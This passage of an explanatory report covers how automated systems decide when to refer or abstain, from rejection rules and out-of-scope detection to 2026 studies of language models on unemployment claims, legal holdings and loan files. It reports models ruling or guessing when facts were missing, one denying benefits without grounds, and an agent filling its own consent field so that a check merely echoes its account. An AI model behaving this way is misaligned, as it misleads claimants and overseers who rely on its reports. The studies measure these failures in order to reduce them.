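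(1 − *p*) + (1 − *d*) × *s*/(1 − *s*) > *d*.

If the unfamiliar cases are exactly the out-of-scope ones, the odds *s*/(1 − *s*) equal *g*(*x*) times the ratio of out-of-scope to in-scope claims. So supporters of a single threshold are right that one number can settle whether to refer, provided the system calculates it from both quantities.

Comparing two claims with the same confidence shows what the ratio adds. Suppose 8 percent of an agency's claims come from railroad workers, and the claimant's job title is the only clue on the form. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer on each claim, and a referral carries a loss of 0.2.

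| | Bookkeeper | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of in-scope claims with this job title | 4% | 2% |
| Share of railroad claims with this job title | 0.4% | 6% |
| Density ratio *g* | 0.1 | 3 |
| Chance that the claim is out of scope | 0.9% | 20.7% |
| Expected cost of ruling | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Chow's rule | Rule | Rule |
| Rule with both quantities | Rule | Refer |

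The second rule is better on average, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If all claims with the same job title got the same score, then out of 10,000 claims the system would refer 232 from dispatchers, of whom only 48 work for railroads. The others work for trucking companies, taxi firms and so on. It would also decide 371 bookkeepers' claims, including about 3 that belong to the federal board.

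Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a similar rule for a designer who wants to accept at least a share *t* of familiar cases. The name stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. Their score is

*r*(*x*) + (*αt*/(1 − *α*)) × *g*(*x*),

where *r*(*x*) is the conditional risk, meaning the expected loss from giving the classifier's answer if the case is familiar. With simple errors this is 1 − *p*(*x*). The weight *α* expresses how much accepting unfamiliar cases matters compared with giving wrong answers. The system declines cases whose score is above a threshold, which the designer sets so that it accepts the required share of familiar cases. On a graph with *r* on one axis and *g* on the other, the boundary is a straight line, so the system might decline a case because of doubt, strangeness or a moderate amount of each.

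When *α* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8. The bookkeeper scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the dispatcher scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.5. An agency using this version doesn't need to know what share of its incoming claims come from railroads, which helps because that share may change from month to month.

Confidence can't replace the missing ratio. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a claim falls outside the rule, a 19 percent chance that the correct answer is "deny" and a 1 percent chance that it is "pay". A model trained only on claims with one of those two answers divides all its probability between them, so it gives "deny" a score of 0.19/0.20, or 95 percent. Another claim is certainly in scope, but the two answers are equally likely, so each scores 50 percent. An agency following Chow's rule would refer the second claim and deny the first, even though the first is probably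 out of scope. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some situations no confidence threshold gives the optimal decisions.

Knowing the form of the best rule helps only if the system can estimate the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested their rule on ImageNet, using an existing unfamiliarity score in place of the true ratio. Half the test images came from outside ImageNet. On five of eight sets of outside images, the rule did better than every other method tested. On the other three it did worse than plain confidence, which they attribute to the available unfamiliarity scores not being very effective on those sets.

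### Learning the ratio without outside examples

Most detectors learn only from familiar cases, because designers don't know in advance what else will turn up. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained this way can guarantee that it will probably find a selector close to the best one, however many independent, labeled cases it receives. This holds whenever the algorithm has at least two different selectors to choose from and must work for any distributions of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

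Two agencies, for example, could have identical records of in-scope claims but receive different misdirected claims, from railroad workers at one and from people who worked in Utah at the other. An algorithm that learns only from the in-scope records will produce the same selector for both agencies, although one needs a selector that picks out dispatchers and the other needs one for people who live near the state line. More in-scope records wouldn't help, because the difference between the agencies isn't in them.

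The proof shows that no guarantee can cover every possible kind of out-of-scope case, but a detector may still work well on the kinds its designers expected. An agency usually has some idea of what to expect, because statutes specify which workers belong to other schemes.

Franc and colleagues propose a way around the limit that uses a batch of unlabeled incoming cases, some familiar and some not. A classifier learns to tell this batch from the familiar training cases. Kinds of case that are more common in the batch probably owe the difference to outsiders. If *π* is the share of outsiders in the batch and *m*(*x*) is how much more common cases like *x* are there than in the training data, then

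*g*(*x*) = (*m*(*x*) − (1 − *π*))/*π*.

In the example above, dispatchers file 2 percent of in-scope claims and 2.32 percent of all incoming claims, so *m* is 1.16. With *π* at 0.08, *g* is (1.16 − 0.92)/0.08 = 3, which matches the table. The agency has to estimate *g* from a difference of about a third of a percentage point, so it would need a lot of claims.

The method worked well on images. Franc and colleagues scored each approach by combining its wrong answers with the outsiders it accepted and averaging over different acceptance rates, so lower is better. On a difficult set of new objects, confidence alone scored 17.5 percent, the estimated ratio alone 14.3 percent, and the two together 6.4 percent. The combination also beat every other method on the remaining four sets. Outsiders made up half of the unlabeled batch in these tests, but Franc and colleagues report that the results hold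 for a wide range of other proportions.

The outsiders in the batch also came from the same sets as those in the test. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained an estimator on one kind of outside image and tested it on others, it often did worse than their versions that used no outside images. This fits with how the "anything else" class failed on hamsters.

The method must also estimate *π*, and for this Franc and colleagues assume that no fraction of the outsiders has the same distribution as the familiar cases. They consider this realistic in practice, but it may not be for an agency. Suppose three-quarters of railroad claims have exactly the same mix of job titles, wages and reasons for leaving as ordinary claims, and only the remaining quarter look different. The incoming batch, with 8 percent railroad claims, would then be indistinguishable from one with 2 percent. The method would miss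 the clerks and bookkeepers entirely, however many claims it processed. It would also give wrong estimates in a recession, because it assumes that ordinary claims look the same in the batch as in the training data.

### The conditions a system is declared fit for

Safety engineers start from a written boundary, the operational design domain, which might specify certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that developers define this domain from their descriptions of the environment and the system, and that the developers' safety claims hold only inside it.

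They illustrate this with the traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the declared domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside that domain, but the model may not have learned it. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The makers have promised that the car can handle both European signs, so these are defects they need to fix, but they have made no promise about the Chinese sign.

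Hodge and colleagues rely on out-of-distribution detection to identify when a system has left its domain. This makes sense for conditions that show up only in the data, such as heavier fog than the designers expected. Other conditions can be checked directly. A car can use satellite navigation to establish that it is in China without examining any signs, just as an agency can establish that an employer is a railroad without examining anybody's wages. Data can also become strange while the system remains inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues mention a temperature module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. Fixing this requires repairing the module, not changing the domain's boundary.

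### Three checks on a landing aircraft

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on what happens inside the model. The landing system receives a camera image during an approach and estimates where four key points of the runway, typically its corners, appear in it. Other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from these points. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels in a corner can put the calculated position off by hundreds of meters.

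Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls for monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. The corresponding checks can give different results for the same approach:

| Check | What it examines | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | Whether conditions are among those the system is qualified for | The operator has approved the system only for daylight, and it is night |
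| Output statistics | Whether the answers are unusual or inconsistent | Several copies of the model put the corners in different places |
| Internal features | Whether the model has found what its answer depends on | The runway is out of the frame, but the model still returns four corners |

The failure in the last row is possible because the model calculates each corner as a weighted average of positions in the image, so it always returns a position, even for a picture of a field. Valentin and colleagues call such a case out-of-model-scope. "Scope" refers to the features the model relies on, not to anyone's authority to land.

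Building the check first required finding out which features matter. The model divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. An algorithm broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring components, using at most eight for any one patch. The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures, and showed runways in different styles. Components that appeared about equally often in all four sources, such as runway edges and threshold markings, counted as content. Those concentrated in one or two sources, such as a simulator's textures, counted as style. Content components carried about 82 percent of the weight in the model's estimates.

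A simple classifier then decides from the components present in an image whether the model has enough information. It rejects an image by default, and each relevant component can only count in favor of accepting it. Using 34 of the 512 components, it separated images with and without a runway with an AUROC of 0.96. Of those 34, 78 percent were content components.

Valentin and colleagues made the test easier by training the classifier on both positive and negative examples. They made the negative ones by cropping the same images so that all four corners were outside the frame. Most detectors have no such outside examples to learn from, so the result doesn't conflict with the learnability proof. They also didn't test whether the check catches failures that the other two would miss, which is the main reason to want it. A high share of content doesn't guarantee good performance either. A version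 of the model trained from scratch relied on content almost as much, at 80 percent, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

Valentin and colleagues also point out that if all four image sources showed only clear skies, a component that responds to clear skies would wrongly count as content. Similarly, if every office that supplied training claims for an unemployment system used the same form, a check on internal features might treat the form's layout as part of what makes a pay cut unreasonable.

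### When statistical difference and scope coincide

All the detectors in this section, including the one for internal features, respond to patterns in data, whereas a rule's scope depends on its text. The patterns match the scope when the recorded facts determine whether the rule applies. If the claim form asks for the employer and the agency has labeled enough past claims by scheme, the ratio *g* is zero for employers covered only by the state and infinite for railroads. The abstention rule derived by Narasimhan and colleagues then declines every railroad claim, whatever the model's confidence, as a gate would. Without the employer's name or a good substitute for it, the ratio for many railroad clerks is close to 1, and no threshold will pick them out.

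A case can also be both unfamiliar and out of scope because someone drew the boundary to match the data. If a manufacturer trained and tested a landing system only in daylight and therefore declared it fit only for daylight, a night image is both unfamiliar to the system and outside its domain. Developers often set a system's domain this way, based on what they have evidence for. Legislatures rarely do. For example, Congress gave railroad workers their own scheme for reasons other than their claims looking unusual.

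A change in the law can put a claim out of scope without making it any more uncertain. Suppose Congress extended the railroad scheme to contractors who repair track, starting on January 1. A contractor's claim filed that day could have the same job title, wages and reason for leaving as one filed the day before. The agency would no longer have authority over such claims, but every density and distance would be the same. The agency would need to update its list of employers, and a detector trained on its old claims could not show that the list was out of date.

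## Whether language models notice that a rule does not apply or facts are missing

A language model can read the rule itself, unlike detectors based on patterns in past data. With the federal railroad statute and a claim that names the employer, it has enough information to conclude that Colorado's rule does not govern the claim. It can also compare a claim with a list of legal requirements and report which facts are missing. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well models do tasks like these. In two, researchers removed critical facts or the correct answer from some cases and counted how often a model answered anyway.

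### Colorado claims with facts withheld

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. Of these, 111 contained everything needed for an answer. They withheld between one and four critical facts from the other 139, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive". They gave the same statutes, regulations and official guidance to four systems: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents.

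Each system first received a plain prompt that asked for a clear determination. Three of them then received a longer prompt, which told them to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the missing facts and not to assume anything unstated. The table shows the share of correct responses:

| System | Complete cases, plain prompt | Inconclusive cases, plain prompt | Complete cases, longer prompt | Inconclusive cases, longer prompt |
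|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the plain prompt, the four systems averaged 15 percent on the inconclusive cases. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56 percent overall, better than any of them. But the plain prompt asked for a determination and didn't mention that the systems could withhold one, so these figures show their default behavior, not their capability.

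The systems did worst when only one fact was missing, because such a claim looks most like a complete one. Sonnet and NotebookLM withheld a decision on just 7 percent of those cases. GPT 5.2 did so on 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts. Sonnet's mistakes also leaned heavily toward denial. It denied benefits in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

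With the longer prompt, GPT 5.2 correctly abstained in about 83 more cases but ruled correctly in about 19 fewer. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sonnet improved on both kinds of case, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it still ruled on more than half of the cases it should have left open.

Afane and colleagues also combined the longer prompt with five published techniques for improving GPT 5.2's reasoning, including working step by step, taking a majority vote over several attempts and having copies of the model debate each other. With these techniques, the model withheld a decision on only 49 to 64 percent of inconclusive cases, compared with 90 percent with the longer prompt alone. Adding explicit instructions to look for gaps raised the figure to between 84 and 96 percent, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50 and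 74 percent.

### A checklist before the ruling

The team's own method is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It separates the question of whether the facts are sufficient from the question of what they imply. If *R* is the set of legal requirements and *F* the set of facts in the claim, the gap is

*G* = {*r* in *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*}.

The system decides a case only if *G* contains nothing critical. To find *G*, it first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance. Three agents then work in sequence, each a call to the same model, Sonnet 4.5, with its own task and the output of the earlier steps. The pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour shows what each agent would do under SPEC's rules.

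The first agent writes the checklist and makes no assessment. The statute requires two items: that the cut was unreasonable, and that the worker objected and did not accept the new terms. Considerations from the state's guide, such as the employer's finances, come below these. Under the guide, lost overtime makes a cut unreasonable only if the employer had guaranteed the overtime. A third category holds principles from case law.

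The second agent compares each item with the claim and marks it as either satisfied, quoting the supporting passage, or unaddressed. It accepts stated facts without proof, so it doesn't ask for payslips to confirm the pay cut. But it must not infer an answer when the claim doesn't mention an item. The statute requires an objection and the claim doesn't mention one, so this is a critical gap. The overtime item is also unaddressed, but it doesn't matter because the claim concerns her hourly rate.

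The third agent reviews the work of the other two and can overturn it. It might check whether her quitting within a week is enough to infer that she objected. If it finds the inference too weak, the system returns "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. An adjudicator can then call her and ask whether she objected.

SPEC was right on 89 percent of complete cases and 89 percent of inconclusive ones. To find out which parts mattered, Afane and colleagues removed or merged them:

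| Version | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89% | 89% |
| Same prompts for every question | 86% | 83% |
| Checklist and comparison merged | 85% | 73% |
| Comparison and review merged | 85% | 70% |
| One agent does everything | 83% | 75% |

Keeping the tasks separate helped much more with noticing gaps than with deciding complete cases. Afane and colleagues conclude that the reviewing agent contributes most, because merging it with the second agent caused the largest drop. This conclusion is less certain, since the three merged versions differ by only about seven of the 139 inconclusive cases, and the single agent did slightly better than either pair.

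The test also suits the method, because Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts that the guidance requires, and the method's checklist is drawn from the same guidance. They acknowledge that gaps in real claims are messier. A worker might say she "wasn't happy about it", her employer might say she agreed, and the two might disagree about whether it matters.

### Choosing a holding when none is right

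Legal authority can be missing as well as facts. When an American court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short statement of that case's holding. CaseHOLD, a dataset for testing legal language models, contains passages from real opinions with this statement removed, and the model must pick the correct one from five options. *Commit or Abstain?* adds "none of these" as a sixth option to all 5,314 items in CaseHOLD's test set. In 1,670 items, it replaces the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so "none of these" becomes the right answer. The other 3,644 items keep the correct holding, so choosing "none of these" is a false abstention.

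The study compares six generative language models with four decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. Some of the results were:

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
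| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of the items where none was correct. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess when tests give no credit for abstaining.

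Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but largely because it abstained so readily. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked a holding in only 22 percent of the items with no correct one, which looks even better, but it also abstained on 58 percent of the items it could have answered. A fairer comparison holds one kind of error fixed. If an operator adjusts pplx-decider until its false abstention rate matches Gemini's 4.2 percent, it correctly abstains on 57.7 percent of the items with no correct holding, compared with 62.2 percent for Gemini. At that setting, the generative model is better at distinguishing items that have a correct holding from those that don't. The decision model's advantage is that an operator can adjust its threshold.

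A generative model's stated confidence did not reliably reveal when no holding was correct. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave a confidence level with each answer. It picked a holding in 60 percent of the items that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 91 percent in these wrong picks. A confidence cutoff of 90 percent reduced them considerably, but an operator would need labeled examples to know that the cutoff had to be that high.

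Training on examples helped more. After training on 10,000 labeled items, Qwen3-8B wrongly picked a holding 38.1 percent of the time and wrongly abstained 7.2 percent of the time. These rates are close to Gemini's, and a law firm could run Qwen3-8B on its own workstation.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, apply the same idea to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They started from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For some versions of each question, they removed the passage that supported the answer and ranked a response that declined above one that answered. Training on pairs of better and worse responses improved the reward models' ability to pick the better one by up to 25.6 percentage points. They had to balance the lengths of the paired responses,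 since a reward model can otherwise learn to prefer a certain length. These results concern the reward models, so they don't show how often a language model trained with one would abstain.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

*Commit or Abstain?* also tests an agreement gate. Gemini and pplx-decider both answer each item, and the system accepts the answer only if they choose the same option. Otherwise, the item goes to a person. This works to the extent that the models don't choose the same wrong holding.

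On 3,720 items, the gate cut wrong citations from 18.4 percent with Gemini alone to 9.4 percent. These include cases where the correct holding was listed but the system chose another. Meanwhile, the share of items that went to a person even though the correct holding was listed rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation is *k* times as costly as one of these needless reviews, the costs per 100 items are

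- Gemini alone: 18.4*k* + 3.0;
- with the gate: 9.4*k* + 12.7.

The gate is the better choice once *k* is above about 1.1. A wrong citation can lead a court to sanction a lawyer, while a needless review takes her one search, so most firms would accept more needless reviews to get fewer wrong citations. She also has to look up the items that had no correct holding. With those included, Gemini alone leaves over a fifth of all items without a citation, and the gate leaves more than a third.

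Of these experiments, removing the correct holding comes closest to testing scope, because the right response is that none of the available authorities is suitable. But the model only has to recognize that five statements don't fit a passage, not that a statement fits and is still unusable, for example because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court overruled it. The study lists both as kinds of missing authority that it did not test.

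### Telling a calculation from a judgment

The software worker's claim had no missing facts, but someone had to judge whether the pay cut was unreasonable. A system could rule on the conditions that need only a calculation and refer those that need judgment, if it can tell them apart. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make this distinction.

Rhodes calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. For example, "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable, but "the disclosure is adequate" is not. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labeled 832 conditions as decidable or not. Some conditions came from tests with obvious labels. Others came from the EU AI Act, guidance by FINRA (which regulates American brokers), and the rules for a deployed AI agent that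 handles credit.

Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the obvious conditions, *κ*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two models always agree, was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these conditions decidable, and Llama labeled 145 decidable. They gave the same label to 123 of the 231, or 53 percent. Two models that labeled conditions at random in those proportions would agree 42 percent of the time, so *κ* for this pair is (0.53 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.2.

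The models also erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o sent 74 percent of the decidable conditions in these texts to a judge, while Llama labeled 37 percent of the judgment conditions decidable. Llama also labeled decidable 39 of the 41 conditions that GPT-4o did, so the two picked out similar conditions as the most mechanical and differed mainly in where they drew the line. An agency can't reliably correct for this by picking the more cautious model, because the order reversed on the credit agent's rules, where GPT-4o labeled 71 percent of the judgment conditions decidable, more than any other model.

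Rhodes suggests that an agent's rules often sound mechanical. One forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so a program that checked it would only confirm the agent's own account, even though the name suggests that a lookup would be enough. Somebody has to read the conversation to find out whether the customer agreed.

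These errors threaten any scheme in which the model decides what to refer. Suppose the model treats whether a pay cut is unreasonable as a calculation, compares 29 percent with some figure of its own and issues a ruling. The claim never reaches an adjudicator, so hiring better adjudicators would not help. The opposite error, referring questions that a few lines of code could answer, is easier to notice because those questions fill the review queue.

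More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure and worked examples, the share of EU AI Act conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65 to 34 percent. Across both regulatory texts, the models agreed on 71 conditions they had previously disagreed on, but their shared label was correct for only 58 percent of them. Labeling all 71 "decidable" would have been correct for 75 percent.

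Accepting only the conditions that all four models labeled decidable worked better on the regulatory texts. There, 97 percent of those labels were correct, but the method found only 21 percent of the decidable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models shared the same bias, 83 percent were correct. An agreement gate like the one for legal citations has the same weakness, because it can't catch a mistake that both models make.

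Rhodes therefore proposes testing the check. The system writes a small program for each condition and uses it only if the program reads fields the agent cannot alter, responds when those fields change and gives the same result when someone rewords the record. On the credit agent's rules, this test admitted 20 conditions, of which 17 (85 percent) were decidable. That share is barely higher than for the models' unanimous vote, which admitted twice as many conditions.

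### How much weight Rhodes's labels can bear

For the regulatory texts, another language model supplied the labels used to decide whether a model was wrong about a condition. The measures of disagreement don't depend on those labels, but the direction of each model's errors does. In the credit agent's rules, only 24 conditions counted as needing judgment, and 20 of those came from rules that both a program and a judge were meant to grade. If those 20 are counted as decidable, only four judgment conditions remain.

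Rhodes repeated the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' labels. Agreement was again low (*κ* between 0.34 and 0.48), but this time all the models erred toward referring rules to a judge. They referred between 45 and 85 percent of the decidable rules and labeled only 3 to 18 percent of the others decidable. Rhodes attributes the difference to testing whole rules instead of separate conditions. On these labels, a system that sorted its own work would mostly refer too much, an error that is expensive but easy to see.

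Rhodes also argues that the models' disagreement doesn't reflect reasonable doubt about hard questions, because they contradict each other confidently. This is weak evidence, since the instructions forbade hedging. Rhodes got better evidence by rephrasing conditions without changing their meaning. GPT-4o changed its label on 44 percent of contested conditions, compared with 7 percent of clear ones, but Llama showed no such pattern.

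Not every referral scheme depends on a model noticing that a rule does not apply or that facts are missing. Chow's rule requires the probability that a decision is right, which an agency can check against past decisions without asking the model what kind of question it faces. People can also sort the conditions in advance, as German lawmakers did when they excluded discretionary decisions from full automation. A single agency with one statute could manage this. Rhodes's argument is stronger for an agent that applies thousands of rules from many regulators, because nobody has time to sort them all.

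### Exceptions to exceptions

An exception within a rule determines whether a requirement applies to a particular person. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 cases with nested exceptions. Every case had complete facts and the models could only answer yes or no, so the study measures whether they apply exceptions correctly, not whether they know when to abstain.

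One set of 68 cases used an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's license. People aged 60 or over are exempt from both requirements, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no license therefore qualifies, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant every time.

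In March 2026, Opus got 61 of the 68 cases right and wrongly rejected the applicant in the other seven. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. Some selectors measure confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree. Such a selector would have accepted all seven rejections instead of abstaining.

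A new prompt instructed Opus to evaluate each exemption separately. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants who should have failed, and overall accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. An instruction meant to reduce one kind of error increased the other, as it did with GPT 5.2 on the Colorado claims.

By April, most of the original failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the original prompt and the same model name. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of 58 construction insurance cases in March, got all 74 right in an enlarged set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60, a difference small enough to be chance. Even when such changes improve accuracy, they are a problem for anyone who set a threshold using the previous month's answers, because the threshold's guarantee applies only to the system that produced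 those answers.

Simpson and colleagues work at Aethis, which is developing a competing rule engine. They report that the engine got all 225 cases right, but they scored every answer against formal rules that the engine executes. A perfect score therefore shows that the engine follows its rules, not that the rules capture the law correctly. They also wrote some of the spacecraft cases after seeing where the models had failed.

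### Thirty-six rules and eleven loan applications

The only one of these studies to test a system on real case files comes from a bank. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. The system extracted 36 rules from the policy and applied each to 11 applications, which makes 396 checks. It gave one of five verdicts on each:

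| Verdict | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

A policy exception is a deviation that the bank may allow but that staff must document. The system has no separate verdict for rules that don't apply. If a rule covers only companies above a certain size and the borrower is smaller, the system returns "compliant". The 290 compliant verdicts therefore include both requirements that borrowers met and requirements that never applied to them, so nobody can tell from the totals how often the system misjudged whether a rule applied.

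In some cases, the system did judge correctly whether a rule applied. Companies above a turnover threshold must complete a full questionnaire on environmental and social risks, while smaller ones need only a shorter form. The system correctly found that one borrower was below the threshold and didn't need the full questionnaire, and then found that the shorter form was missing.

Most of the "missing information" verdicts arose because a rule referred to a document the system could not open. Connecting the system to the document would help in these cases, but asking the borrower for more facts would not. The boundary between "missing information" and "non-compliant" was also unclear. The system reported that one application lacked a required analysis of industry risk, and Voboril counts this as correct because the analysis wasn't among the documents the system had received. But the bank might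 have had it elsewhere, in which case "missing information" would have been the better verdict.

Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in the applications, and the system flagged 11 of them. One of the two misses was a failure to abstain. The application lacked the financial conditions, called covenants, that the borrower should have agreed to. It listed some covenants at the end, but they belonged to an earlier loan. The system could not determine which loan they applied to. It could have asked for manual review, but it did not flag the missing covenants.

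Voboril and an expert from the bank examined only selected findings. They confirmed several problems that staff had overlooked and found that the system raised too many flags more often than too few. They did not check all 396 verdicts, so the study can't show how many of the 25 "missing information" verdicts were wrong or how many more there should have been.

### What remains untested on real case files

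The experiments cover different reasons for abstaining, so a good result in one says little about the others:

| Study | Reason for abstaining that it tests | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Afane and colleagues | Missing facts | Questions written for the test |
| *Commit or Abstain?* | Missing authority, which is close to scope | Passages from real opinions, with holdings replaced |
| Franzone and colleagues | Missing authority | Written questions, with passages removed |
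| Rhodes | The kind of question | Conditions taken from regulations and an agent's rules |
| Simpson and colleagues | None, though it tests whether a requirement applies | Invented and statutory rules, with constructed cases |
| Voboril | Missing facts and the need for judgment, without full error rates | Real loan applications |

None of them gives a model a complete case that belongs to another decision-maker and checks whether the model refers it there. Such a test would be easy to build from the Colorado questions. Researchers could change only the employer in the complete claims to a railroad and count how many the model still decides. They could also change the employer to a shop that sells model trains, to see whether the model refers elsewhere claims that it should decide. Running both versions with and without the federal statute would show whether a model can notice that a rule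 does not apply without being given the law that displaces it.

Tests on real files would also have to reflect how often each problem occurs. Afane and colleagues cite another study of unemployment claims, in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of cases, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. Whether it would be depends on the system SPEC is compared with. If 87 percent of claims were inconclusive and each system's accuracy on each type of case stayed the same, SPEC's lead over Gemini 3 with the longer prompt would grow from 14 to about 21 percentage points. Its lead over GPT 5.2 with that prompt would shrink from 9 points to about 2, because GPT 5.2 was slightly better than SPEC on inconclusive cases and trailed it only on complete ones.

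## Whether general-purpose models and agents know when to stop

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general-purpose models only partly learn from general training to stop when they should, and that some kinds of training make them worse at it. This matters to agencies that would rather rely on a model to stop by itself than build checklists and agreement gates around it.

### Questions without an answer

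Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, and evaluated 20 models. A question counts as unanswerable for one of six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience;
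- the context leaves out a fact that the answer depends on;
- the user's intention is unclear.

For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines, asks for the weight or points out the problem. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions that a model passes. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

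Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers are famously unknown to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each stage of training affects abstention using Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage. Training on example conversations and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but made it worse on questions with a missing fact, the kind an unemployment agency sees most. The last stage, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems a program can check, reduced abstention overall.

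Developers use similar training to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training concentrates on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. However, the 24 percent figure comes from only two models, and raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

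Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause, because it favors definite answers. Kalai and colleagues found that benchmarks create the same incentive to guess.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published results on the full benchmark for the leading models of 2026. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, but tested only Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a version of it trained to abstain. Newer results from other tests are similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions and again found that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. The reasoning models also spent at least as long reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable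 ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three models that read both images and text almost never abstained on unanswerable questions when the prompt did not invite them to.

### Signs of recognition inside the model

Reasoning models often express doubt in their chain of thought but still give a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the grader read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty.

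In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on between 17 and 54 percent of the problems. Otherwise, they either invented the missing detail or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit.

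The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly answered "I don't know". When the researchers told it that the problem was unanswerable and asked for an explanation, it could also usually explain what was wrong.

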